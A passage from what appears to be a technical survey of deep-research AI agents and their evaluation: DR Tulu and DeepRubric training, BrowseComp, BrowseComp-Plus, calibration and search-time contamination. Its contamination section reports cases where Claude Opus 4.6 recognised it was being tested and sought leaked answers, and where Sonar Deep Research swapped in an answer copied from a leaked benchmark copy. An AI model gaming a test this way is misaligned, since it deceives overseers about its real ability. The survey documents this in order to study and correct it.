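| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
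| DR Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu, then reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI's deep research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the published average from 53.9 to 65.6, but the four scores in the second row average 54.5, so the gain is closer to 11 points than 12. At 65.6, a small open agent matched OpenAI's product at the time, at about a thousandth of the cost per question.

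However, OpenAI's agent scored higher on three of the four benchmarks. DR Tulu's lead comes entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, where citations make up half of the score. Without that half, OpenAI's agent averages 68.4 and DR Tulu 67.4. Format may also explain some of the citation gap, since DR Tulu cites specific passages, while OpenAI's agent gave only links and the evaluators had to download the pages.

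Reinforcement learning still improved citations on ScholarQA-CS2, raising precision from 65.3 after supervised fine-tuning to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6. Outcome-only training, by contrast, left Zhang and colleagues' 30B agent supporting fewer facts than before. An agent can therefore learn to cite better when the reward covers citations, although a recall of 71.6 still leaves many claims partly or wholly unsupported.

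Judge models also produced all of these scores. ResearchQA used GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that graded the agent in training. The other three benchmarks used GPT-4.1 or Google's Gemini models, and the agent improved on those as well, so it can't have learned only the quirks of one judge. But different judges may share weaknesses, such as accepting a confident statement that none of them can check.

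A smaller test came closer to checking the facts because GPT-4.1, again the grader, could compare the reports with key facts that medical experts had already established for 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. DR Tulu recovered fewer of those facts than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro with search, but it was competitive on how well its citations supported its claims.

### Which part of the method did the work

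Before reinforcement learning, DR Tulu was trained to imitate example runs from GPT-5. This raised its average score by about 22 points, twice as much as reinforcement learning did, so DR Tulu is partly a small model that learned to write reports like GPT-5's.

The changing rubrics made less difference during reinforcement learning than their prominence in the paper suggests. Using only the fixed criteria written from search results lowered the average score by up to 2 points, though the gap widened as training continued. Both versions beat random rewards.

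In a separate test of fixed rubrics, Shao and colleagues trained for 500 steps on scientific questions, starting from an earlier fine-tuned model that averaged 54.7 across four benchmarks. One general rubric for all questions raised the average to 54.8, criteria written from memory raised it to 55.6, and criteria written from search results raised it to 56.7. The largest gain came almost entirely from ScholarQA-CS2, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. Scores on the other three benchmarks barely moved or fell slightly.

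A strong judge wasn't essential. When the researchers replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. The length of training mattered more, as the agent gained another 6 points between step 1,000 and the final step, 4,000. The full run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip).

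The evidence on the citation reward is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues split the training at step 650 and continued with and without this reward until step 1,300. The version without it averaged slightly higher, 61.2 against 60.6, and they concluded that most of the gains came from the rubrics. But both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. In the main run, the researchers switched the reward off at step 650. The agent apparently kept citing well for a while, but its citations then got worse, and the researchers had to switch the reward on again at step 3,350.

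A high training reward didn't guarantee good reports. A version that skipped supervised fine-tuning earned the highest rewards in training but did much worse on the benchmarks. The researchers suggest that when all the reports in a group are poor, the judge may choose between them on superficial features.

### Whether practice on short answers carries over to reports

Shao and colleagues argue that training on short-answer questions does not extend to realistic reports. Their main evidence is that open agents trained this way scored poorly. Two agents with 7 billion parameters each, Search-R1 and ASearcher, averaged 14.9 and 10.3 on the four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, calling short-answer questions an "effective proxy" for open-ended research because both require long searches. Their agents wrote higher-scoring reports after training on short answers alone.

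Missing citations explain part of the disagreement. The open agents in the DR Tulu comparison gave no citations, so they got zero for half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score. The last column below leaves that half out.

| Agent | Published average | Average without the citation half |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7B | 14.9 | 20.4 |
| ASearcher, 7B | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| WebExplorer, 8B | 44.4 | 55.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 50.0 | 61.6 |
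| DR Tulu, 8B | 65.6 | 67.4 |

DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch shrinks from 15.6 points to 5.8. Search-R1 and ASearcher remain far behind, so something else explains most of their gap. An agent can also practise citing on short-answer questions. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an agent on runs that ended in a correct short answer, but required citations in those runs and discarded any run that cited invented sources.

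Model size explains less of the difference in scores. On DeepResearch Bench, the smallest agent that Zhang and colleagues trained, with 4 billion parameters, scored 34.8 after outcome-only training, while the larger Search-R1 scored 9.5. Zhang and colleagues also started from Qwen3 models, which already reason at length, while Search-R1 started from the older Qwen2.5.

The instructions and the surrounding software can matter as much as training. Shao and colleagues asked every agent for a full report, but WebThinker, a 32-billion-parameter agent, averaged 28.9 in its default mode and 50.2 in its report-writing mode. On ScholarQA-CS2, a closely related version gave answers nearly 50 times as long in report mode. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 33.3 on DeepResearch Bench when it was given ten search results, but 18.2 when it had to run the search itself with DR Tulu's tools. An agent can therefore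 score low because it wrote too little, even if it is good at finding evidence.

Shao and colleagues compare finished agents that differ in many ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of short-answer training. Zhang and colleagues compare the same model before and after training. Their agents gained at most 1.8 points on DeepResearch Bench from outcome-only training and 4.5 from citation-aware training. DR Tulu gained 6.4 points on the same benchmark from training on reports, but it started from a different model and had a very long training run.

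Shao and colleagues report one better-controlled result, from the supervised stage. Removing the long-form examples substantially lowered scores on all the report benchmarks, while removing the short-answer examples left them largely unchanged. There was also some transfer from long-form training to short answers, as reinforcement learning on long-form questions alone raised DR Tulu's average accuracy on three short-answer tests from 58.0% to 61.3%.

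The evidence best supports the view that training on short answers transfers only partly to reports. It can improve the searching that a report depends on, but the ability to write the report must come from the starting model, from examples or from a reward for reports. Low scores for agents such as Search-R1 don't refute Zhang and colleagues, but gains of one or two points are too small to make short answers a good substitute for training on reports.

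In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) agree with Shao and colleagues but train on both kinds of task. Their 35B agent scored 64.6% on BrowseComp and 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench. The DeepResearch Bench score is less impressive than it looks, because they organised their training rubrics for reports under the same four headings that the benchmark uses for grading.

### DeepRubric: finding the evidence before writing the question

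DR Tulu starts each rubric with a question, and a model then has to predict what a good answer needs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence first. Its program starts with a broad topic, retrieves documents about it, and splits the topic into narrower questions. It repeats this up to three levels down, producing an "evidence tree" with about 39 end points, each backed by documents. A language model then selects about five end points and uses them to write both a research question and its criteria.

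For example, a tree on low-emission zones might branch into air quality, hospital admissions and other policies from the same period. One branch might end at a smoking ban in one of the cities, with a document that gives the ban's date. The model could write a question about the zones' effect on health and a criterion that the report should mention the ban. The judge model receives the criterion with its evidence, so it can check a factual criterion against a source.

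A typical question has seven criteria, roughly four on facts and three on reasoning, such as whether the report compares two explanations. The rubric score makes up half of the total reward, and format, citations and searching make up the rest. The rubrics stay fixed during training, unlike DR Tulu's.

Zhu and colleagues trained an 8B agent from the same starting model as DR Tulu. It averaged 68.3 on three of the four benchmarks (all but HealthBench), compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 1,900 steps, and needed 750 GPU-hours instead of 9,700. Part of that reduction came from searching a local collection of documents instead of the live web, but the agent also needed only about a seventh as many runs. The comparison doesn't include DR Tulu's final version, which averages 69.8 on the same three benchmarks in the scores Shao and colleagues published.

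To test the tree itself, the researchers kept the questions the same and changed only how they wrote the criteria. After 75 steps, the agent averaged 67.1 with criteria from the tree, 64.8 with criteria written from memory and 63.3 with criteria written from search results. GPT-5.1 had revised more than 90% of the tree-based question and rubric pairs, and without its revisions the agent's average with tree criteria fell to 65.6, only 0.8 points above its average with criteria from memory. Searching first made the criteria worse here but better for DR Tulu. Both differences are under two points, so it is unclear from either paper whether searching helps.

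Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether the rubrics could detect false statements. They changed three to five facts in each of 750 reports, such as names, dates or whether a result had been replicated. A judge using the tree-based rubrics scored the original above the altered copy in about 94% of pairs, compared with about 87% for rubrics written from search results. This is good evidence that specific criteria make a better reward, but even with the tree-based rubrics, the altered copy scored at least as high as the original in about 6% of pairs.

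People also compared the reports, which is rare in this research. Three evaluators read 30 pairs of reports without knowing which agent had written them. On factual support, they preferred the DeepRubric agent's report in 15 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, with 8 ties. On overall quality, they preferred the DeepRubric agent's in 12 and DR Tulu's in 8, with 10 ties. With so few pairs, chance could explain either result.

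Even with better criteria, the method can grade only the questions it generates from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. The health official's question has no tree, and the most important evidence may be in a city's own admissions records, which neither collection is likely to contain.

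## BrowseComp: what it measures and what a high score leaves out

Because reports are hard to grade, developers often advertise research agents by how well they find short answers. They widely quote BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A judge model compares each of the agent's answers with the known one, and the score is the percentage that match. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, OpenAI likened BrowseComp to programming contests, which are an incomplete but useful test of coding agents.

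### Building a question backwards

People wrote all of the questions. Each writer, or trainer, started from a fact and worked backwards. Suppose the fact is the title of a paper about air pollution and children's lungs. The trainer looks up the authors and learns that the first took a degree in Wales and the last once played chess for a national team. The question could then be: "Which paper on air pollution and children's lungs, published between 2015 and 2020, has a first author who took a degree in Wales and a last author who played chess for a national team?" (This example is invented, since OpenAI discourages people from publishing the real ones.)

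If 2,000 papers fit the topic and the dates, an agent that checks them one by one may have to look up 4,000 authors, while someone who already has the title needs to look up only two. A cleverer agent would start with the rarest clue, because few international chess players become lung researchers. BrowseComp rewards this ingenuity, and also persistence when the first idea fails.

The trainers who wrote BrowseComp's questions confirmed that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of deep research could not solve them. They also ran five Google searches to make sure the answer wasn't on the first page of results, and aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to solve. Each answer had to be short, indisputable and unlikely to change.

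A trainer can't check every paper, so a second paper might also fit a question's clues. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that trainers reduced this risk by choosing topics they knew well and combining several clues. OpenAI also dropped 21 of the original 1,287 questions because their reference answers were ambiguous or wrong.

### From 2% to more than 90%

OpenAI had trainers attempt 1,255 of the questions, none of which they had written themselves. They answered 367 within two hours, and 317 of those answers matched the reference (Lee, 2025, *BrowseComp*). Human performance is usually given as 29.2%, but this is the share of questions they answered, whether or not the answer was right. The share they answered correctly, about 25%, is the better number to compare with an agent's accuracy.

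Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. o1 scored 9.9% without browsing, and deep research scored 51.5%. Better reasoning, even without web access, helped more than giving GPT-4o a browser. Deep research had both better reasoning and web access. OpenAI had also trained it on similar tasks, so Lee regards its score as more of an upper bound for the time than a fair comparison with the other models.

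Deep research solved 16% of the questions on every attempt and never solved another 14%. When OpenAI gave it the answers to those unsolved questions, it could find supporting evidence for most of them, so its main difficulty was working out what to search for.

By late 2026, leading models scored about 91% to 92%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, which tracks published scores, lists 92.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and 91.9% for Meituan's LongCat-2.5 in November. One percentage point is about 13 of the benchmark's 1,266 questions, and any of these scores could easily have been a point higher or lower on a different set of the same size and kind. The benchmark can no longer be used to rank the leading models, and leaked answers may have inflated some of the scores.

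Much smaller models now score well too. Steel.dev, another tracker, lists a score of 84.0% for AREX-2, an open 27-billion-parameter agent that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released in September 2026. AREX-2 can take up to 1,500 turns on a question. The best 30-billion-parameter agent that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 24.8% with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

Most of these scores come from a model running with tools and settings chosen by its developer, and that set-up may differ from the product people use. OpenAI notes that its research set-up can produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. Google did publish a score of 85.9% for a product, Deep Research Max, but it had already reported the same score for the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search and browsing tools. The extra revising in Deep Research Max may affect its reports, but it made no difference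 on BrowseComp.

### What more searching and more agents add

Even in OpenAI's first tests, accuracy rose steadily as deep research browsed more. OpenAI also let the agent attempt each question many times and then chose one of its answers. This improved performance by up to 25%, according to Weights & Biases, and the best method was to choose the answer the agent had said it was most confident in. The method suits BrowseComp because an agent that happens to find the right paper can confirm that both authors fit, while a wrong paper usually leaves a clue unexplained.

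Developers now allow very long runs. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model could use up to 10 million tokens per question, ten times what fits in its context window. Whenever the context reached 200,000 tokens, the software condensed earlier material to make room.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the software makes room in its context window. According to Steel.dev, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% when the software discarded its history and 69.0% when the software used a simple method to condense it. Compaction made little difference for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has a million-token window. It scored 91.2% with compaction and 90.4% without.

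Running several agents at once raises scores further:

| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, pre-release settings | 90.5% | 93.6% |

The developers measured all of these scores themselves. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), and the higher one is for four agents working in parallel. The last row shows Anthropic's best result, from a team of ten agents. All ten saw the question and could message each other, and one acted as lead. The team was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, but it cost more.

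BrowseComp questions are unusually easy to divide among agents. Ten agents could each check 200 of the 2,000 papers, and only one agent has to find the right one. A report on low-emission zones requires comparing the studies, so extra agents may help less with the writing than with the search.

### What a correct answer leaves out

BrowseComp doesn't test writing, since an answer may be only a name or a date. It also doesn't test whether an agent can weigh conflicting sources, because trainers chose answers that nobody would dispute. Its questions also differ from some real requests, since Lee points out that real users may be unsure of their facts or get some wrong. Someone looking for the chess player's paper might misremember the game as bridge, and a useful agent would have to notice the mistake.

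Each BrowseComp question has a single answer, so the benchmark also can't measure whether an agent has found everything relevant. Anthropic tests that separately with DeepSearchQA, which has 900 tasks that require an exhaustive list.

The judge model grades only the final answer, so citations don't affect the score. An outcome reward has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained a 30B agent with one, and their results show that a higher BrowseComp score can come with weaker evidence.

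Every BrowseComp question has an answer, so an agent never has to recognise that the evidence doesn't exist. A wrong answer also scores no lower than admitting ignorance, so an agent that is only 10% sure improves its expected score by guessing. If no adequate study exists, a health official would be better served by an agent that reports finding none.

Other tests penalise guessing. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge without web access, Anthropic subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives zero for declining to answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Opus 4.8 on this test, but its rate of false answers was 6% higher. Elsewhere in its evaluations, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

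### How well confidence matches accuracy

BrowseComp does ask agents to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. This doesn't affect the score, but it allows a measurement of calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a version of the benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a standard formula. It groups answers by stated confidence and calculates:

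calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)

Suppose an agent is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 30% confident in each of 40 answers, of which 4 (10%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 points.

OpenAI reported a calibration error of 69% for GPT-4o without browsing and 82% with it. Inspect Evals repeated the tests and found errors of 56% and 80%, although its test with browsing covered only the first 276 questions. GPT-4o got more than 97% of the questions wrong even with browsing, so these errors are close to its average confidence. Web access therefore made the model much more confident.

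OpenAI reported a calibration error of 91% for deep research, which Lee found suspiciously high. The figure is hard to reconcile with the standard formula, under which an agent that is right 51.5% of the time and always claims to be 100% sure has an error of only 48.5%. To reach 91%, the agent would have to be very sure of most of its wrong answers and very doubtful of most of its right ones. Choosing its most confident answer would then have lowered its accuracy, but OpenAI found that doing so raised it. OpenAI did not publish its formula, so the 91% is better read as a sign of overconfidence than as a measure of its size.

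An agent's stated confidence can help decide which answers to recheck, even if the agent is overconfident on average. The open agents in *BrowseConf* were much more accurate when they stated high confidence, and almost never right when they stated low confidence. Having them try again only when confidence was low also saved many tokens.

It is unclear whether the newest agents are better calibrated on BrowseComp. OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give only their accuracy, and Anthropic's charts for Opus 5 plot accuracy against cost and speed.

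### BrowseComp-Plus: separating the model from the search engine

A BrowseComp score depends on the search engine as well as the model, and the web changes from one test to the next. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents that every agent searches. Researchers can then change either the model or the search engine while keeping the other the same.

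They built the collection in three steps:

1. They gave o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported each clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 supplied no usable evidence, and another 137 because they couldn't download every page. Some of the links were ones that o3 had made up.
2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passages that supported each clue and searched for missing evidence, and 830 questions passed.
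3. To make the search harder, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones. The researchers ran these through Google and added the results as distracting documents.

On average, a question has about six evidence documents and 76 distractors. The benchmark may be easier than the original because it excludes questions whose evidence neither o3 nor the students could assemble.

Chen and colleagues compared several retrievers, the parts of a search engine that pick out documents. BM25, a traditional method, looks for the words in the query and gives more weight to rare ones. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that compares meanings, so it can match "physician" with "doctor". The last three columns of the table are for agents using Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

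| Model | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Calibration error | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 9.1% | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 16.8% | 91.8% | 56.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 40.3% | 60.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 12.8% | 58.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 54.7% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
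| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 44.1% | 64.9% | 41.5% |

Changing only the retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, while the agent made slightly fewer searches. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 with the BM25 retriever but lost to it with the better one. A gap of a few points between two companies' BrowseComp scores could therefore reflect differences in their search engines.

GPT-4.1 had much more trouble finding the evidence than using it. It answered 93.5% of questions correctly when given all the evidence documents, compared with 35.4% when it had to search. Part of that gap arose because each search showed only the first 512 tokens of a document. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy to 43.6%.

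Calibration varied widely between models of similar accuracy. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 answered about the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was more than four times as large. More reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration. Raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced the smaller gpt-oss model's calibration error from 36.3% to 27.8%, but the larger model's error barely changed, even though its accuracy rose by 18 points.

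A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues also tried one with 9.8 million and concluded that the ranking of retrievers and agents held up. But they ran only two agents on it, and both scored about 10% or less, so the test is weak evidence about strong agents. Newer variants are larger, and *CORE* (2026) uses one with 553 million documents.

BrowseComp-Plus also measures how well agents cite their sources, which the original score does not. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that are on the students' list of evidence for the question, and recall is the share of listed documents that the agent cites. OpenAI's o3 had higher precision than GPT-5 but lower recall. GPT-5 retrieved 79% of the listed documents and cited 62%, so a reader checking its answer would see less evidence than the agent had found.

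Better retrieval also improved citations. With BM25, GPT-5's citation precision was 71.8% and its recall 51.3%, both about 11 points lower than with the better retriever. The search engine may therefore cause some of the bad citations.

These figures don't measure whether a report's citations support its claims. If a cited document isn't on the students' list, it counts against the agent even when it supports the claim. The agent also gets credit for citing a listed document when the sentence citing it misstates what it says.

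## Benchmark scores inflated by answers found online

Researchers normally keep a benchmark fair by excluding its questions and answers from the model's training data. Otherwise the model may remember the answers, and its score will overstate its ability. For example, the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers re-created a well-known mathematics benchmark with new questions.

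This safeguard isn't enough for an agent that can browse, because the agent may find the answers during the test. Suppose a benchmark asks in which month London's Ultra Low Emission Zone started, and someone has posted the whole benchmark online. The agent searches for the question, opens the posted copy and reads "April 2019". It gets full marks, just as if it had found the date on an official website. Researchers call this search-time contamination, and it makes a score a worse guide to how the agent will do on questions whose answers nobody has posted.

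### OpenAI's two responses

OpenAI discussed the problem in its system card for the first deep research agent. The company wanted to measure how well the agent could solve problems by itself, partly to judge how dangerous the agent might be. Answer keys, grading rubrics, finished solutions and forum discussions containing hints could all raise its score if they were on the public web.

Some of the tests were hacking exercises, where an agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a secret string of text. If the agent opens a published solution and copies the string, the contamination is obvious. A run is harder to judge if the agent comes across part of a solution, or the exercise's source code, without looking for a solution. OpenAI does not count a run as contaminated if the agent looks for a solution but finds only solutions to other exercises.

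OpenAI first blocked sites that contain answers and built classifiers to estimate how much the remaining leaks matter. It then wrote new tests and kept them private. Unpublished tests offer better protection, but outsiders can't check the questions or try them on other agents.

When answers have leaked, a high score is poor evidence that a model has an ability, but the score can still serve as an upper limit. A low score despite the leaks is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. For example, even when OpenAI included the contaminated attempts, none of the models it tested reached its threshold for high risk in cybersecurity.

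### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at the AI data company Scale AI measured how often agents come across a copy of the test. They ran three Perplexity agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

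| Share of questions contaminated | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| GPQA | 2.3% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Han and colleagues summarise the rate as about 3%, which is closer to the rate on HLE than on SimpleQA. In one HLE run, Sonar Deep Research reached a wrong answer, compared it with the answer in an uploaded copy, and gave the uploaded answer instead.

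On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the drop applies only to the contaminated questions, so it would lower the overall HLE score by about half a point, or 13 questions. This small difference could still change the order of two closely matched models.

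Hugging Face is probably not the only source of leaks. When the researchers excluded pages published after each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. The excluded pages may have included ordinary new information as well as copies or discussions of the questions, so the drop doesn't show how much leaks contributed. GPQA scores hardly changed, even without any search, because the models could answer most of its questions on their own.

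The usual protections for datasets had failed in these cases. Benchmark designers often include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI developers recognise the dataset and exclude it from training. Some people who re-uploaded HLE and GPQA had removed the string. The official copies of both benchmarks were available only to approved users, but any of those users could post a public copy.

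### How much a leaked answer helps

A link to a copy of the benchmark doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguished three types of contamination:

1. In benchmark metadata leakage, a search returns a link that appears to belong to a benchmark or a bank of exam questions.
2. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's wording, or the passage that the question came from, but not the answer.
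3. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question together with its correct answer.

The open agent Tongyi DeepResearch was tested on 6,803 questions from five medical benchmarks and a set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). A turn in the table is one round of reasoning and searching.

| Benchmark | Average turns | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy without web search | Accuracy with web search |
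|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 15.9 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 6.2 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 9.9 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 6.6 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, 149 questions | 14.2 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 10.2 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Only explicit answers reliably improved the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% one turn later. The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted turns with no answer yet as wrong. Some websites listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, which misled the agent for a turn or two before it corrected itself. Suspicious links alone made no consistent difference. The agent was more accurate on questions with such links in four benchmarks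 and less accurate in the other two.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination can inflate HLE scores by up to 4%, which looks too high for this set of questions. Their estimate matches the gap between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 for which no suspicious link appeared, but those 77 may have been harder than the rest. The agent found a leaked answer to only three questions and got all three right. If it would otherwise have got all three wrong, its total would have been 34 correct answers instead of 37, a difference of 2 percentage points. The detector may have missed some leaks, though, since it caught 83% of those that people found in a sample from Medbullets.

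The effect on MedMCQA may be larger. The agent was right on about 95% of the questions with a leaked answer and 85% of the others. The leaks added about 2.5 points to its total score if it would otherwise have got 85% of the leaked questions right, and more than 5 points if it would have got only 72.5% right, which was its score without web search.

Most of the benefit of searching still seems genuine. Web access raised the agent's score on MedXpertQA by 12 points, but the researchers found leaked answers to fewer than 1% of its questions.

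An agent may also find many leaked answers without gaining much from them. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added more than a few points. Han and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, but exam questions also circulate on study sites and forums, which a check for Hugging Face links doesn't cover.

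Valyu, a commercial agent that draws on curated sources, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers, the leakage rate was much higher (the paper gives it as 78% in one place and 65 questions out of 100 in another). Valyu can search PubMed, which contains those abstracts. This kind of leak is harder to criticize, because a research agent should find the study that answers a medical question.

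### Corrections to BrowseComp scores

Han and colleagues recommended testing research agents on benchmarks designed to test search, such as BrowseComp, instead of exams such as HLE, but answers to BrowseComp's questions have leaked too.

On 6 March 2026, Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving the software it uses to detect cheating. In the multi-agent run, the new software flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved 8 of them. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

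The single-agent score fell by the same amount, from 83.97% to 83.73%. The software flagged three solutions that an earlier check had missed, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the problems. This correction may be slightly too large, since the model had solved most of the 11 other problems without the leaks. Both corrections cover only leaks the software could detect, so others may remain. A similar check on HLE found three more cases and lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

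In a few cases, the model worked out that it was being tested and looked for the answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, also records this behaviour.

Leaked answers can also enter the training data of later models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that some BrowseComp answers had probably entered the training data of Claude Mythos Preview, despite its efforts to exclude them. Without web access or a separate reasoning phase, the model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, but in some long responses it reasoned towards the answer. Among short responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. Even that figure probably includes some answers the model worked out from general knowledge, since o1 had answered 9.9% without browsing when the benchmark was new.

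Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with search. If it had memorised the full 15.1% of answers, and would otherwise have solved those questions as often as the rest, its memory added a little over 2 points to that score. The gain is well below 15.1 points because the model could have found many of those answers by searching. This rough estimate suggests that answers in the training data may now affect BrowseComp scores more than answers found during the test.

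Developers have added more safeguards against leaks during testing. For HLE, Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a list of blocked sites and a tool that can open only links already seen in the run. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviews every run for leaked answers, and Anthropic marks the answer wrong when a leak is confirmed. The card reports no BrowseComp score in its section on search.

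A fixed collection of documents, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, prevents the agent from reaching newly leaked answers. Wang and colleagues recommend testing every agent in such a closed environment, but this doesn't show how an agent copes with the live web, where the health official's evidence is.

### Whether more searching finds more leaks

An agent that opens more pages has more chances to find a leaked answer, and finding a leaked question can lead it to the answer. On four of the six benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, an agent that had retrieved a question's wording was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely, at each later turn, to find the question and answer together.

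Longer runs don't always contain more leaks. Tongyi DeepResearch took about as many turns on HLE as on MedMCQA, but found leaked answers to 2% of the HLE questions and 24% of the MedMCQA ones. In the Scale AI study, Sonar Deep Research found copies of GPQA about twice as often as the two lighter agents, but found copies of HLE equally often and SimpleQA slightly less often.

For BrowseComp, the counts of flagged problems, 11 in the multi-agent run and 3 in the single-agent run, can't show whether leaked answers explain the gain from using several agents, because the 3 came on top of cases that Anthropic had already caught. But the scores are more informative, since using several agents raised Opus 4.6's score by 2.84 points both before and after the corrections. Leaks on the scale of those corrections, about a quarter of a point, would also explain very little of the larger gain that Anthropic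 reported for Claude Mythos 5.

The measured effect of search-time contamination is small on total BrowseComp scores but may be several points on MedMCQA. So far, the difference seems to depend more on how widely people have copied a test's answers than on how long the agent searches.

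## How finished reports are scored

The health official needs a report on low-emission zones that covers the question well and cites sources that support its claims. A report can do one without the other, so DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark used to compare several of the open agents, scores them separately.

### A quality score and a citation score

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Specialists with more than five years' experience proposed the tasks. To make the mix of topics realistic, the researchers matched it to the mix in about 44,000 research requests that people had sent to a chatbot with web search.

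The quality score, which they call RACE, takes four steps:

1. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and decides how much weight to give to comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. It then writes detailed criteria under each heading.
2. A language model removes all citations and reference lists from the report, because long or complicated citations can distort the judge's marks.
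3. The judge reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and marks both on every criterion.
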